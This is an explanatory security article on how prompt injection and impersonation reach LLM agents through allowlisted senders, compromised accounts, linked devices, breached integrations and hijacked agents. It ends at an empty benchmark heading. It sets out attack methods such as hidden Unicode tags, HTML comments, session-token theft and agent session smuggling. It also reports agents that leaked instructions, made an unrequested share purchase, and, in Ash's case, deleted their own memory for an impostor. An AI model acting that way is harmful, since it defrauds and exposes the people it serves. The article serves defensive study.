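# Detecting prompt injection from trusted senders in LLM agents

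## Prompt injection and how a sender allowlist works

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) reads inputs, chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as email, payments or a command line. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text the model will read, such as an email, web page, attachment or chat message, and the model follows them instead of the instructions of the people it works for. In a plain chatbot this usually produces a bad answer, but an agent may send a file or pay a bill.

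Many agents therefore accept messages only from an allowlist of sender identities, and the software drops or holds messages from everyone else. The senders on the list, called trusted senders, are mostly people's accounts, but they can also be devices, online services or other agents. An allowlist does little against an attacker who writes from an account already on it, partly because of how language models process text and partly because of what the allowlist check compares.

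### One stream of text

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and message through chat apps. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a host program called the gateway combines each incoming message with the chat history, the agent's skills and its permitted tools, then sends everything to the LLM. The LLM receives this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the owner's rules and a stranger's message reach it in the same form.

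Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless program pastes them into a database query and runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the query before any user input goes in, so that the database cannot parse the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups the two attacks together and explains that this solution does not work for prompt injection because natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

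Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* reviews the usual remedies, such as detecting attempts, training models to prioritise instructions over data, and marking the data for the model. All of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'", the NCSC said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as a confusable deputy, a program that an outsider can manipulate into using its authority for the outsider's benefit.

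Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the same observation into a theorem. An LLM first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "pay" gets the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Now suppose that an ideal classifier looks at one of the model's internal representations and has to tell whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate it can reach is

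error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie in the representations they produce. TV is 1 if the two never overlap and 0 if they have identical distributions. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible classifier still errs once in a hundred cases, and at 0 it does no better than a coin toss.

Attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, computes each new internal state as a weighted sum over trusted and untrusted positions alike, so a stranger's words can influence whether the agent calls a tool. Training cannot ensure that the model will behave the same way under every encoding of a request, because it covers a finite set of examples and the possible encodings are infinite. Pant and colleagues therefore conclude that no mechanism working only inside this shared pipeline can guarantee perfect protection.

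The theorem relies on an overlap that is obvious for raw tokens, but Pant and colleagues assume it without proof for the later, context-dependent states, where any separation would have to happen. Even if perfect prevention is impossible, the failure rate could be high or low. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a crowdsourced contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks, in which the success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack as successful only when the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful actions alone was probably higher. The same page cites success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them.

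Developers also wrap outside text in delimiters and role labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) regards these as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. Pant and colleagues exempt some designs from their theorem, including agents in which a program outside the model decides whether a tool may run. A sender allowlist is also a program outside the model, and clever wording has no effect on it, but it only filters incoming messages and doesn't restrict the agent's actions.

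### Instructors and correspondents

A popular rule for separating instructions from data is that an agent should not follow any instructions in text labeled "data". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that developers can rarely enforce this rule provably, and that a more nuanced policy would require finding the instructions in the data and deciding which to follow. An agent that works through email and chat needs the more nuanced policy because its legitimate instructions arrive through the same channels as everything else.

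An LLM agent's trusted senders fall into two groups. An authorised instructor is one whose requests the agent should carry out. A known correspondent is one whose messages the agent should read as information but not obey.

Suppose Ana has an agent that reads her mail and chat and can pay invoices. Ben, her bookkeeper, is an authorised instructor. He has sent the agent 400 messages so far, and when he tells it to pay an invoice, it pays. A supplier who emails invoices to Ana is only a known correspondent. The agent should take the amount and due date from the supplier's mail, but disregard a line in it that says to forward Ana's bank statements.

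An attacker who gets into the supplier's mailbox can obtain the bank statements only by writing something that makes the model treat information as an order. This is prompt injection in the proper sense, and a more resistant model makes it harder. An attacker in Ben's account can just ask the agent to pay an invoice, and the agent pays it because it is meant to follow instructions from that account.

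Perfect separation of instructions from data would not help here, since the message is an instruction and comes from an account authorised to give one. The security property in the theorem requires that disguising a request's encoding does not change what the agent permits, but it explicitly allows the agent's behaviour to depend on what the request asks for. A plain payment request from Ben's account therefore does not violate it.

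Correspondents can also do harm, even when the agent obeys none of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that hostile data can still do damage through the arguments of a tool call. The attacker in the supplier's mailbox could change the bank account number on the next invoice without including any instructions.

### The check in Claude Code channels

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs in a terminal on the user's computer. A feature called channels, still a research preview, delivers outside messages to a running session. A channel is a small server program on the same machine, and Anthropic supplies ready-made ones for Telegram, Discord and iMessage.

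With Telegram and Discord, users add the first account to the allowlist by pairing. The user sends any message to their own bot, which replies with a code. The user then approves the code in the Claude Code session, and the channel adds the sending account's ID to the list. A stranger who finds the bot can also message it but has no access to the session, so pairing links the chat account to someone who was at the terminal at the time of approval.

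From then on every message goes through the same test:

1. The channel program fetches the new message from the chat platform.
2. It reads the ID that the platform has assigned to the sending account.
3. It looks for that ID on the allowlist.
4. If the ID is missing, it drops the message silently. If the ID is there, it passes the text to the session, inside a tag that names the channel.

The test runs in ordinary code before anything reaches the model, so the text of a message cannot change the result. Anthropic warns developers who build their own channels that a channel without such a test is "a prompt injection vector", because anyone who can reach it can send text to the model.

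Anthropic also tells developers to check the sender's ID rather than the chat room's ID, because the two differ in a group chat. If Ana's allowlist contained a group's ID, every current and future member of that group could write to her agent.

iMessage works differently. At startup the channel looks up the user's own addresses in the computer's Messages database and admits them automatically, so a text to oneself reaches the agent without any pairing. The user adds other people by handle. This is convenient, and it also means that whatever can send from one of Ana's addresses gets through without a separate approval for the device it came from.

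The check only establishes whether a sender is on the list, not whether they are meant to instruct the agent, like Ben, or only correspond with it, like the supplier. In practice, everyone on the list can give the agent instructions. A listed sender can even approve the agent's use of tools by chat, so Anthropic advises users to list only people they trust with that authority.

### The check in OpenClaw

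OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for direct messages. The owner chooses one for each channel, and the gateway applies it before processing each message.

| Policy | What the gateway does with a direct message from an unknown sender |
|---|---|
| Pairing (the usual default) | Replies with a code and ignores the sender until the owner approves it |
| Allowlist | Blocks the message and offers no code |
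| Open | Accepts the message; the owner must first have put a wildcard on the list |
| Disabled | Ignores it, as it ignores all direct messages |

A pairing code expires after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests, which limits how many approval requests strangers can send the owner. When the owner approves a request, the gateway writes the sender to a file on the host and merges that file with any list in the configuration. A few channels have a different default. On ClickClack, a workspace chat service, the gateway trusts every member of the workspace unless the owner changes the setting, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

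In group chats, the gateway first applies the group rules, which determine whether it accepts the group and which members may trigger the agent there. It then checks whether the message mentions the agent or replies to it. Replying to one of the agent's messages does not let an unlisted sender bypass the allowlist. OpenClaw treats an open policy, which lets any member trigger the agent, as a normal choice for a private room of family or colleagues. Anthropic tells developers to avoid this room-level trust, but it is reasonable as long as the owner knows who is in the room.

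OpenClaw offers a second list for slash commands, the short typed commands that control the agent directly. Without one, the ordinary allowlist determines who can use them. Requests in plain language have no second list, and they can lead the agent to run commands on the host machine. In a setup with one trusted operator, OpenClaw by default lets the agent do this without asking for approval.

The project's documentation distinguishes between who may trigger the agent and what other text reaches the model along with the trigger. By default, the gateway passes on quoted replies, thread history and forwarding details as it received them, whoever wrote them. If Ben replies to a stranger's post in a group and addresses the agent, the model receives the stranger's words along with his. The owner can restrict this extra context to listed senders, but that filter only works on text that the chat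 platform marks as someone else's. It doesn't catch a paragraph that Ben copies and pastes, because the paragraph arrives as part of his own message.

OpenClaw's *Security and access control* describes prompt injection as being "about untrusted content, not just who can DM the bot". Even when only the owner can message the agent, web pages, documents, pasted logs and emails can all carry instructions. OpenClaw therefore treats messages that come in through its Gmail connection as untrusted content, even when the owner's own system delivers them.

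### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC establish

A chat platform assigns the sender's ID based on who has logged in. Email originally had no equivalent, because the sending software fills in the "From" line and the basic mail protocol doesn't verify it. Three later standards add some verification, using records that the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes in the internet's domain name system.

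SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. The receiving server checks whether the machine delivering the message is on that list. It looks up the domain in the return address used for delivery, which most readers never see and which can differ from the "From" line. Ordinary forwarding often makes this check fail because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list.

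DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a method of digitally signing email. The sending server signs the body of the message and some of its headers, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key from the signing domain's records. A valid signature shows that the domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. It doesn't show whether the signing domain is related to the address in the "From" line.

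DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) fixes this by passing a message only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner also publishes a policy that asks receivers to deliver failing messages anyway, put them in the spam folder, or reject them.

A DMARC pass therefore establishes that the message came through systems the visible domain had authorised, but not which person sent it. DMARC relies on the mail provider to prevent Ben's colleagues from sending mail under his address. It doesn't check the name displayed beside the address. An attacker who registers a domain that looks like Ben's can publish correct records for it and pass all three checks.

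An agent with an email allowlist should therefore match the full address and also require a DMARC pass, because anyone can forge the sender address. Mail that an intruder sends from Ben's real mailbox still passes both checks, since it leaves through the right servers with the right signature.

### An impostor with the owner's display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 experiment in which the model itself had to judge who was writing. The OpenClaw agents had email accounts, command-line access and a place on a Discord chat server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. In the eighth case study, a researcher kept asking an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and replied that such requests should go to its owner, Chris.

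The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because changing a display name doesn't change the user ID, and the agent detected the mismatch.

Next the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. The researcher's user ID was the same in both channels, but in the new one Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded there. Ash inferred from the display name and tone that it was talking to its owner, and made no further checks. It began to prepare a shutdown. On request, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, persona and records of past interactions, then accepted a new name and a new administrator.

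Shapira and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. Several researchers tried to pose as the owner and failed before one succeeded, so the case proves that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Ash ran on a single model, Kimi K2.5, with hardly any restrictions on its tools. The same disguise still worked after the two weeks were over, when one of the researchers used it to have Ash email a defamatory "emergency" warning to its contacts.

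They propose writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions, next to the display name, so that the agent can check a sender's ID against the owner's in every channel. They add that this helps only on platforms that offer a stable ID, and becomes much harder for an agent that works across many services. An allowlist like Claude Code's would have stopped the impostor if Chris had been the only person on it. But these agents also had to talk to other people, so the agent needed to know which permitted sender was the owner, and a single-level allowlist doesn't record that.

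*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) proposes a metadata envelope to fill this gap. The paper, by a security executive, covers nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. The framework, never the user, attaches a block of data to each incoming message with the sender's identity, the channel, the time and the routing. The agent's instructions tell the model to rely only on this block to determine where a message came from. Everything a user could have written or chosen, including display names, quoted text and forwarded messages, goes into sections labeled "untrusted".

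The envelope gives the model the right information and should defeat a simple trick like a changed display name, but the evidence for it is thin. Maiti calls it "cryptographically structured" but specifies no signature scheme, and reports lower compliance with injected instructions in testing without giving figures. The model still receives the envelope and the attacker's text in one stream, and Maiti ranks this layer as the most brittle of the four in the design because it depends on the LLM following instructions about how to read its input.

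### What a passed check proves

In impersonation, as in Ash's case, the attacker writes from a different account and makes it look like the owner's. A sound identity check stops this by comparing account IDs, which differ however convincing the name is. In a compromise, the attacker writes from the owner's real account, so the message passes the same check.

Suppose Ana's agent has the best check available. Ben's permanent user ID is on the allowlist, and code compares the sender's ID with the list before a message reaches the model. The 401st message from Ben's account is a request to pay an invoice. The ID matches, so the agent reads the request. The match proves that Ben's account sent the message.

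Passing the allowlist check does not prove that Ben typed the message. Somebody at his unlocked laptop may have typed it, or an intruder who used a stolen password to carry out an account takeover. Even if Ben sent it, he may not have written all of the text, because he could have forwarded a supplier's email or pasted in a page whose last paragraph he never read. And even if he wrote every word, he may have been deceived, for example by a caller who posed as Ana and talked him into the payment.

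Stronger account authentication would not stop an intruder who is using Ben's phone. If Ben's chat app signed each message with a cryptographic key, the signature would shut out an impostor on another account, but the intruder's messages would still carry a valid signature. The allowlist contains Ben's ID but nothing from his 400 earlier messages, so what he normally asks for, and when, does not affect whether the next message gets through.

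## How malicious instructions arrive through trusted accounts and devices

An attacker can reach Ana's agent under a trusted identity in five ways. They can take over Ben's account, get hold of one of his devices, or breach a service whose messages the agent accepts. They can also plant text that an honest sender passes on, or hijack an agent that writes on a sender's behalf. Each method leaves different traces, many of them in records held by Ben's mail provider or employer, which Ana's agent cannot see.

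Attackers have used stolen accounts, linked devices and breached services in real incidents, mostly to defraud people or steal data. The evidence that a compromised sender can steer an LLM agent comes mainly from laboratory demonstrations.

### A stolen password or session token

An attacker who has Ben's password can sign in as him unless the account also requires a code or an approval on his phone (multifactor authentication). Attackers get around that second step by stealing a session token, a string that the service gives Ben's browser after he signs in. The browser then sends the token in place of the password and second step, so anyone with a copy can use Ben's account until the token expires or the service revokes it.

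Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled attack that the security company's own testers staged. They began inside an ordinary employee's mailbox and used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, at almost every step:

1. They had Copilot create an inbox rule that moved sign-in notifications to the Deleted Items folder.
2. Copilot picked out the company's executives from the employee's mail and drafted a message to the CEO in the employee's writing style, based on a conversation the two were already having.
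3. The CEO clicked a link that posed as an invoice. It led through a proxy server that captured the CEO's password and session token, which got the testers past multifactor authentication.
4. In the CEO's mailbox, Copilot turned up a wire transfer of $247,500 awaiting final approval. The testers wrote to the finance team from that mailbox and asked for a change to the recipient's bank details.
5. A forwarding rule sent the finance team's replies to the testers and hid them from the CEO, so the testers could answer any questions themselves.

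A finance team received a request from the CEO's real mailbox to change payment details. The message passed every authentication check, named a real transaction and matched the CEO's usual tone, and the team changed the details and paid. The message would also have passed authentication if it had been sent to an agent with the CEO on its allowlist. It was an ordinary business request with no hidden text, so a filter for injected instructions would have had nothing to detect.

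This was a single staged run by a company that sells defences against such attacks. It shows that the steps can work together, but not how often an attacker gets through all of them. Criminals do use the same method. In *Phishing attacks shift from people to AI* (Mashabane, 2026), Richard Frost of the consultancy Armata Cyber Security describes one incident. The attacker used a customer's compromised mailbox to send a fake invoice for the balance of a transaction, and meanwhile asked the supplier to refund the original deposit. Frost says attackers often join existing email threads in this way, which gives them the names, amounts and dates that make a request believable.

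Most traces of a compromise are in the account itself, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar place, a new inbox or forwarding rule, or a burst of deletions. Barracuda's testers hid the sign-in notices from the account's owner and then deleted the messages connected with the fraud, but a service that monitors new inbox rules could still have detected the compromise. Ana's agent can't see any of this when Ben works for another company. It has only the message, and in Barracuda's scenario the only odd thing in it was the request to change bank details.

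### A phishing email with the same sender and recipient

On 7 October 2026, Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing email that had the same mailbox in its "From" and "To" fields. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email looked like ordinary internal correspondence. It came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that check a sender's reputation.

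The email targeted both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. It had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the body, that led to malware or credential theft. It also contained hidden instructions that could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary. The email was part of a real attack, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or whether any assistant followed the instructions.

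The matching sender and recipient addresses do not show whether the attacker compromised the mailbox or spoofed its address. An intruder can send a message from the mailbox to itself and blind-copy the real targets, who then see only a familiar internal address. A forger can put the same address in both fields without access to the mailbox. The domain's good reputation fits a compromised account slightly better, but a weak DMARC policy would also let many forgeries through. The published description does not include the DMARC result; a pass would have suggested a compromised account, and a failure would have suggested a forgery.

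If the "From" address is on the allowlist, an agent that checks only that address would accept the email in both cases.

### A stolen, infected or newly linked device

Signal and WhatsApp let people use one account on several devices. To add a laptop or tablet, the user normally scans a QR code with their phone. Messages from the new device carry the same account identity, so an allowlist that contains the user's ID accepts messages from all their linked devices, including one that an attacker has linked.

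Google reports that Russian-aligned groups have exploited Signal's linked-devices feature with malicious QR codes. Scanning one immediately linked the victim's account to the attacker's device. Google calls this the most novel and widely used technique in those groups' attempts on Signal accounts. According to *Linked Devices*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods, the attacker can send messages from the linked device as well as read the victim's messages and contacts. A similar attack on WhatsApp, called GhostPairing, came to light in 2025. Malwarebytes' *Signal and WhatsApp accounts targeted in phishing campaign* (2026) describes how the attacker tricks the victim into completing WhatsApp's own pairing procedure, which silently adds the attacker's browser to the account.

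In February 2026, two German agencies warned of attempts on the Signal accounts of senior military officials, diplomats and investigative journalists across Europe, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Use QR Code Scams on Signal and Impersonate Support Teams* (2026). In March, the Dutch intelligence services described a large-scale campaign by Russian state-backed hackers against Signal and WhatsApp. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) reports that thousands of accounts were compromised worldwide. The attackers did not break the apps' encryption. In a statement included in eWeek's *Russian-Linked Phishing Campaign Targets Signal, WhatsApp Users*, Signal attributed the attacks to phishing that tricked users into giving up their text-message codes or PINs.

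The FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, distinguish two schemes. In a full takeover, the victim hands over a PIN and a verification code and loses the account. Ben would notice this quickly and could phone Ana to warn her. In a linked-device attack, Ben and the attacker both have access, so Ben may suspect nothing.

A linked device also makes the attacker's messages harder to pick out. Ana's agent would receive Ben's real messages and the attacker's under one ID, perhaps within the same hour, so it would need to assess each message separately. The attacker can also read Ben's earlier messages and learn how he usually words a request. The clearest trace is an extra entry in the list of linked devices in Ben's app, but he will see it only if he checks the list. The American agencies say the attackers used captured accounts to read messages and phish other people, but do not mention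 instructions to AI agents.

A stolen phone or an infected laptop may not leave even that trace. The attacker uses a session Ben opened himself, so no new device appears in the list. If malware sends the message from Ben's own laptop, the network address is also the usual one. The FBI and CISA expect the campaign may turn to malware as it develops. Ana's agent can still check the message itself and the time it arrived.

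### A breached service or a malicious integration

Agents also receive messages from services such as calendars, help desks and customer databases. One service usually connects to another through an OAuth token, a string that lets an application act within someone's account without knowing the password. Anyone who steals the token can do whatever the application had permission to do, without the account owner clicking on anything.

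In 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens to take data from many customers of Salesloft, whose product Drift runs AI chatbots on company websites. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that the intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other applications. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August they exported large amounts of customer data from Salesforce, a widely used sales database, and searched it for passwords and access keys. On 9 August they also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, but Google's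 investigators did not confirm the email access until 28 August, 19 days after it happened.

Larsen, an analyst at Google, said over 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Cyber Jill's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the stolen tokens also included ones for services such as Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

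The attackers stole data. Larsen and colleagues do not report that the attackers planted instructions for any agent, but the tokens could have made that possible. A thief with a Slack token that permits sending messages could write to a company's agent as an integration the agent already accepts. The message would pass the allowlist check because it would carry the integration's usual ID.

A breached integration leaves sign-in traces. The Drift attackers connected with unfamiliar client software, often through the anonymising network Tor, and ran bulk queries. They deleted the records of their query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived. Those logs belong to the customer whose data the service handles, so if the integration is Ana's own, her company can check them, but it can't check the sign-in history of Ben's personal account.

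An integration can also turn malicious without any theft. The postmark-mcp package let agents send email through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. The security company Koi found that the first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. The developer later deleted the package from npm, the public registry that distributed it, but this did not remove copies already installed.

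The backdoor's reach is uncertain. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails daily. ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the removal, so downloads cannot have continued at 1,500 a week for much more than a week.

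The traces here were an extra recipient in the mail logs and a new version number. There was no suspicious sign-in to find because nobody broke into an account. The package copied mail and gave the agent no instructions, but an update could just as easily have added some to the text that the tool returns to the model. MITRE (2026) describes a similar demonstration from January 2026, in which researchers published an OpenClaw skill (a downloadable extension) containing a hidden malicious prompt. They exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour.

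### An honest sender who passes the text on

A trusted sender can unknowingly relay an attack by forwarding, quoting or pasting malicious text. The attacker doesn't need access to Ben's account or devices, only a way to show him text that he is likely to send on. The message correctly passes the allowlist check because Ben did send it.

Ben can't see some of this text. Microsoft (2026) describes a technique called ASCII smuggling, which uses Unicode tag characters. These don't appear on the screen, but the model receives them as text. If a supplier's email contained an instruction in these characters, Ben would see an ordinary invoice and forward the instruction with it. Attackers also use the characters to disguise keywords from detectors. Barracuda's October analysis lists four other common hiding places: comments in the email's HTML, text made invisible by styling, Base64 encoding (which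 turns text into a string that looks random), and zero-width characters. Some of these survive only certain kinds of relay. For example, an HTML comment is lost if Ben copies only the visible text, but invisible characters can be copied with the words around them.

An attacker doesn't have to hide an instruction in a long email thread or attached report that nobody reads closely. Lionel Dartnall of the security company Check Point told Mashabane that an attacker can leave an instruction in a harmless-looking email, where it stays until an AI assistant scans the inbox for an unrelated task. The assistant may then act on it weeks after the email passed the allowlist check.

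Attackers can also send text through a trusted service without taking over an account. In January 2026, people received a wave of spam from the customer-support systems of companies including Live Nation, Capcom and Tinder, all of which used the support platform Zendesk. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that the emails often got past spam filters. Zendesk denied a breach and called the problem relay spam, in which attackers exploit misconfigured email servers to send scam messages. The emails were bogus legal notices meant for people, but an agent with one of those support addresses on its allowlist would have accepted them too.

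The same news brief describes a laboratory attack on Google's Gemini in which researchers placed malicious prompts in Google Calendar event descriptions. The prompts could make Gemini reveal details of private meetings. The calendar was a trusted source for Gemini, but an outsider had written the event descriptions.

Someone who unknowingly forwards malicious instructions may leave nothing unusual in the sign-in logs. Ben writes from his own phone, from his usual location and at a normal hour. His covering note is in his normal style, and only the passage below it is out of character, so a detector that averages over the whole message could miss the change. The content offers better evidence, such as invisible characters, sentences addressed to an AI model, or a request in the forwarded text that Ben has never made himself. An alert of this kind doesn't mean Ben is compromised.

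### A contact's hijacked agent

If Ben has an agent that answers his email, an attacker can hijack the agent with a prompt injection and make it write to Ana's agent. The attacker doesn't need Ben's password or phone. The message comes from Ben's real account, through software he authorised, and in his agent's usual style.

Morris II, a computer worm that researchers built in 2024, was an early laboratory version of this. According to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, its prompt tricks a model into producing another malicious prompt and carrying out the instructions. An infected email assistant can extract personal data, such as phone and credit card numbers, and send malicious emails from a mailbox that the next recipient may already trust. The researchers tested the worm on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, an open-source model, according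 to IBM's *Self-replicating Morris II worm targets AI email assistants*. All three models are long out of date, so the worm illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about current agents.

The security company Radware demonstrated ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT's connections to email and other apps. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* lists four forms of the attack: a malicious email that makes ChatGPT leak data, a malicious file that does the same, instructions that stay in ChatGPT's memory, and an attack that spreads to other people. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025.

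Radware warned that a single email could start a worm-like campaign. In SecurityWeek's description of how it would spread, ChatGPT passed recent email addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker, who then sent out the malicious email. An allowlist would stop that email if it came from an unknown address. The attack on memory matters more for trusted senders. Once the attacker's rules were in the agent's long-term memory, the agent carried out hidden actions every time someone used it, so deleting the original email would not have been enough to clean the agent.

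The defamatory warning that Ash sent its contacts in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment was closer to a real case because it came from Ash's own account.

Agents can also talk to each other directly, without email. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol through which agents from different companies delegate tasks to one another. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack on such conversations and called it agent session smuggling. A financial assistant passed a user's request for market news to a research assistant, which the team had made malicious. Before it returned the news, the research assistant sent the financial assistant a series of extra messages. The team ran the attack in two versions:

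- The research assistant asked what looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation.
- The research assistant added processing requirements to the task, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for.

The user received the news summary as expected. The developer's interface showed the extra exchanges, but an ordinary chat window probably would not have.

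Palo Alto Networks has not seen this attack outside the laboratory. Its team built the malicious agent and reported no success rate, so the result applies only to one pair of agents in a setup the team designed. The company recommends that agents identify themselves with cryptographically signed descriptions, which prevents impersonation, but acknowledges that a signature does not stop someone from subverting an already trusted agent. In these tests, a request for market news led to questions about the user's private conversation and to a share purchase. A check that compared each message with the original task could have detected both.

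### OpenClaw's assessment of its own access threats

OpenClaw's developers and users maintain a draft threat model for the agent. Its page on how attackers get in, *Initial access (AML.TA0004)*, has three entries and lists the residual risk of each, which is the risk left after existing protections. The likelihood and impact ratings come from OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*.

| Threat | How the attacker proceeds | Likelihood | Impact | Residual risk |
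|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-code interception | Obtains a pairing code while it is valid, by looking over a shoulder, watching network traffic or deceiving someone | Low | High | Medium |
| AllowFrom spoofing | Forges an identity on the allowlist (OpenClaw's setting for the list is called AllowFrom), for example a phone number or username | Low | High | Medium |
| Token theft | Steals login tokens from the agent's files, through malware, access to the device or an exposed backup | Medium | High | High |

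Pairing codes expire, which limits interception, and codes for nodes (devices that connect to the gateway) last only five minutes. OpenClaw counters spoofing by grading identifiers, from hardest to easiest to fake: "verified", "asserted", "unverified" and "mutable", which covers names that users can change. The gateway uses the lower of the grades for the entry on the list and the incoming identity. By default it requires at least "asserted", so a changeable username on the list does not admit anyone. The residual risk is medium because some chat channels remain vulnerable to spoofing.

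Token theft gets the highest rating because OpenClaw stores its tokens on disk in plain text, protected only by file permissions. According to MITRE's investigation, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet in January 2026 and was able to read credentials for connected applications. Someone who steals the token for a chat channel can write as the agent, and the message looks the same as a real one to a contact who trusts the agent.

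None of the three entries covers an intruder using a listed sender's real account, so the medium rating for AllowFrom spoofing does not include that risk. OpenClaw also excludes prompt injection from its vulnerability reports unless it bypasses a security boundary, and a message that an intruder sends from Ben's real account passes the gateway's check without bypassing it. This exclusion is reasonable because a software project can't secure Ben's mailbox.

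### How often accounts are compromised

The FBI and CISA's count of thousands of messaging accounts covers one campaign against people of interest to Russian intelligence. For ordinary companies, Barracuda reports that attackers use one in seven compromised accounts to launch further attacks (Help Net Security, *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response*, 2026).

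The risk from any single correspondent also depends on how often takeovers happen. Suppose that each of Ana's correspondents works at a company with 100 mailboxes, that a third of these companies have exactly one takeover in a given month, and that every mailbox is equally likely to be the victim. If attackers use one in seven of the mailboxes they take over for further attacks, the chance that this happens to a particular correspondent's mailbox is 1/3 × 1/100 × 1/7, or about 0.05% a month. With 30 such correspondents, Ana could expect it to happen to one of them about once in six years. This result changes in proportion to the assumed takeover rate. Attackers prefer to target executives and finance staff, so the risk from someone like Ben is probably higher than average. Barracuda also sells email security, and its customers may not be typical.

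Few of these takeovers have involved instructions to an AI system so far. In *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026), Darktrace, which sells protection against such attacks, acknowledged that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims. That count would probably not include a plain payment request from a stolen account, since the request contains nothing that looks like an injection.

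### Signals that could expose each route

Four kinds of signal could reveal a compromised sender. Sign-in signals include the device, location and software used to access the account, and usually only the account's provider or the sender's employer can see them. The other three are in the message itself: its request, its writing style, and content such as hidden characters or text addressed to a model.

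| Route | What reaches the allowlist check | Sign-in | Request | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password or session token | The sender's real address or ID | New place or device; new inbox rules | New bank details or other unusual request | Weak if the intruder imitates old messages | Often nothing |
| Newly linked device | The sender's real ID | Extra device on the account | Unusual request among the sender's genuine ones | Possible change from one message to the next | Often nothing |
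| Stolen or infected device | The sender's real ID | Often nothing; a stolen phone may show a new place | Unusual request or hour | Possible change | Often nothing |
| Breached or malicious service | The service's usual ID or connection | Unfamiliar software or network after token theft; nothing if the developer changed the code | Request outside the service's normal role | Departure from the service's fixed format | Instructions where the service normally sends data |
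| Unwitting relay | The honest sender's real ID | None | Request in the forwarded text that the sender never makes | Break between the sender's own words and the rest | Hidden characters; text addressed to a model |
| Hijacked agent of a contact | The contact's or agent's real ID | Usually none | Request unrelated to the task | Weak, because the same agent is writing | Text addressed to a model; the same passage from several senders |

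## How agents respond to requests made under a trusted name

After a message from Ben's account passes the allowlist check, the model decides what to do with it. ClawSafety, a benchmark published in April 2026, tested how agents respond to emails that appeared to come from colleagues. The agents did what the attacker wanted in 45% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Newer models resist injected text much better, but their developers test them mainly on content from outsiders. None of those tests covers a harmful request from someone the agent is supposed to obey.

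### The ClawSafety benchmark

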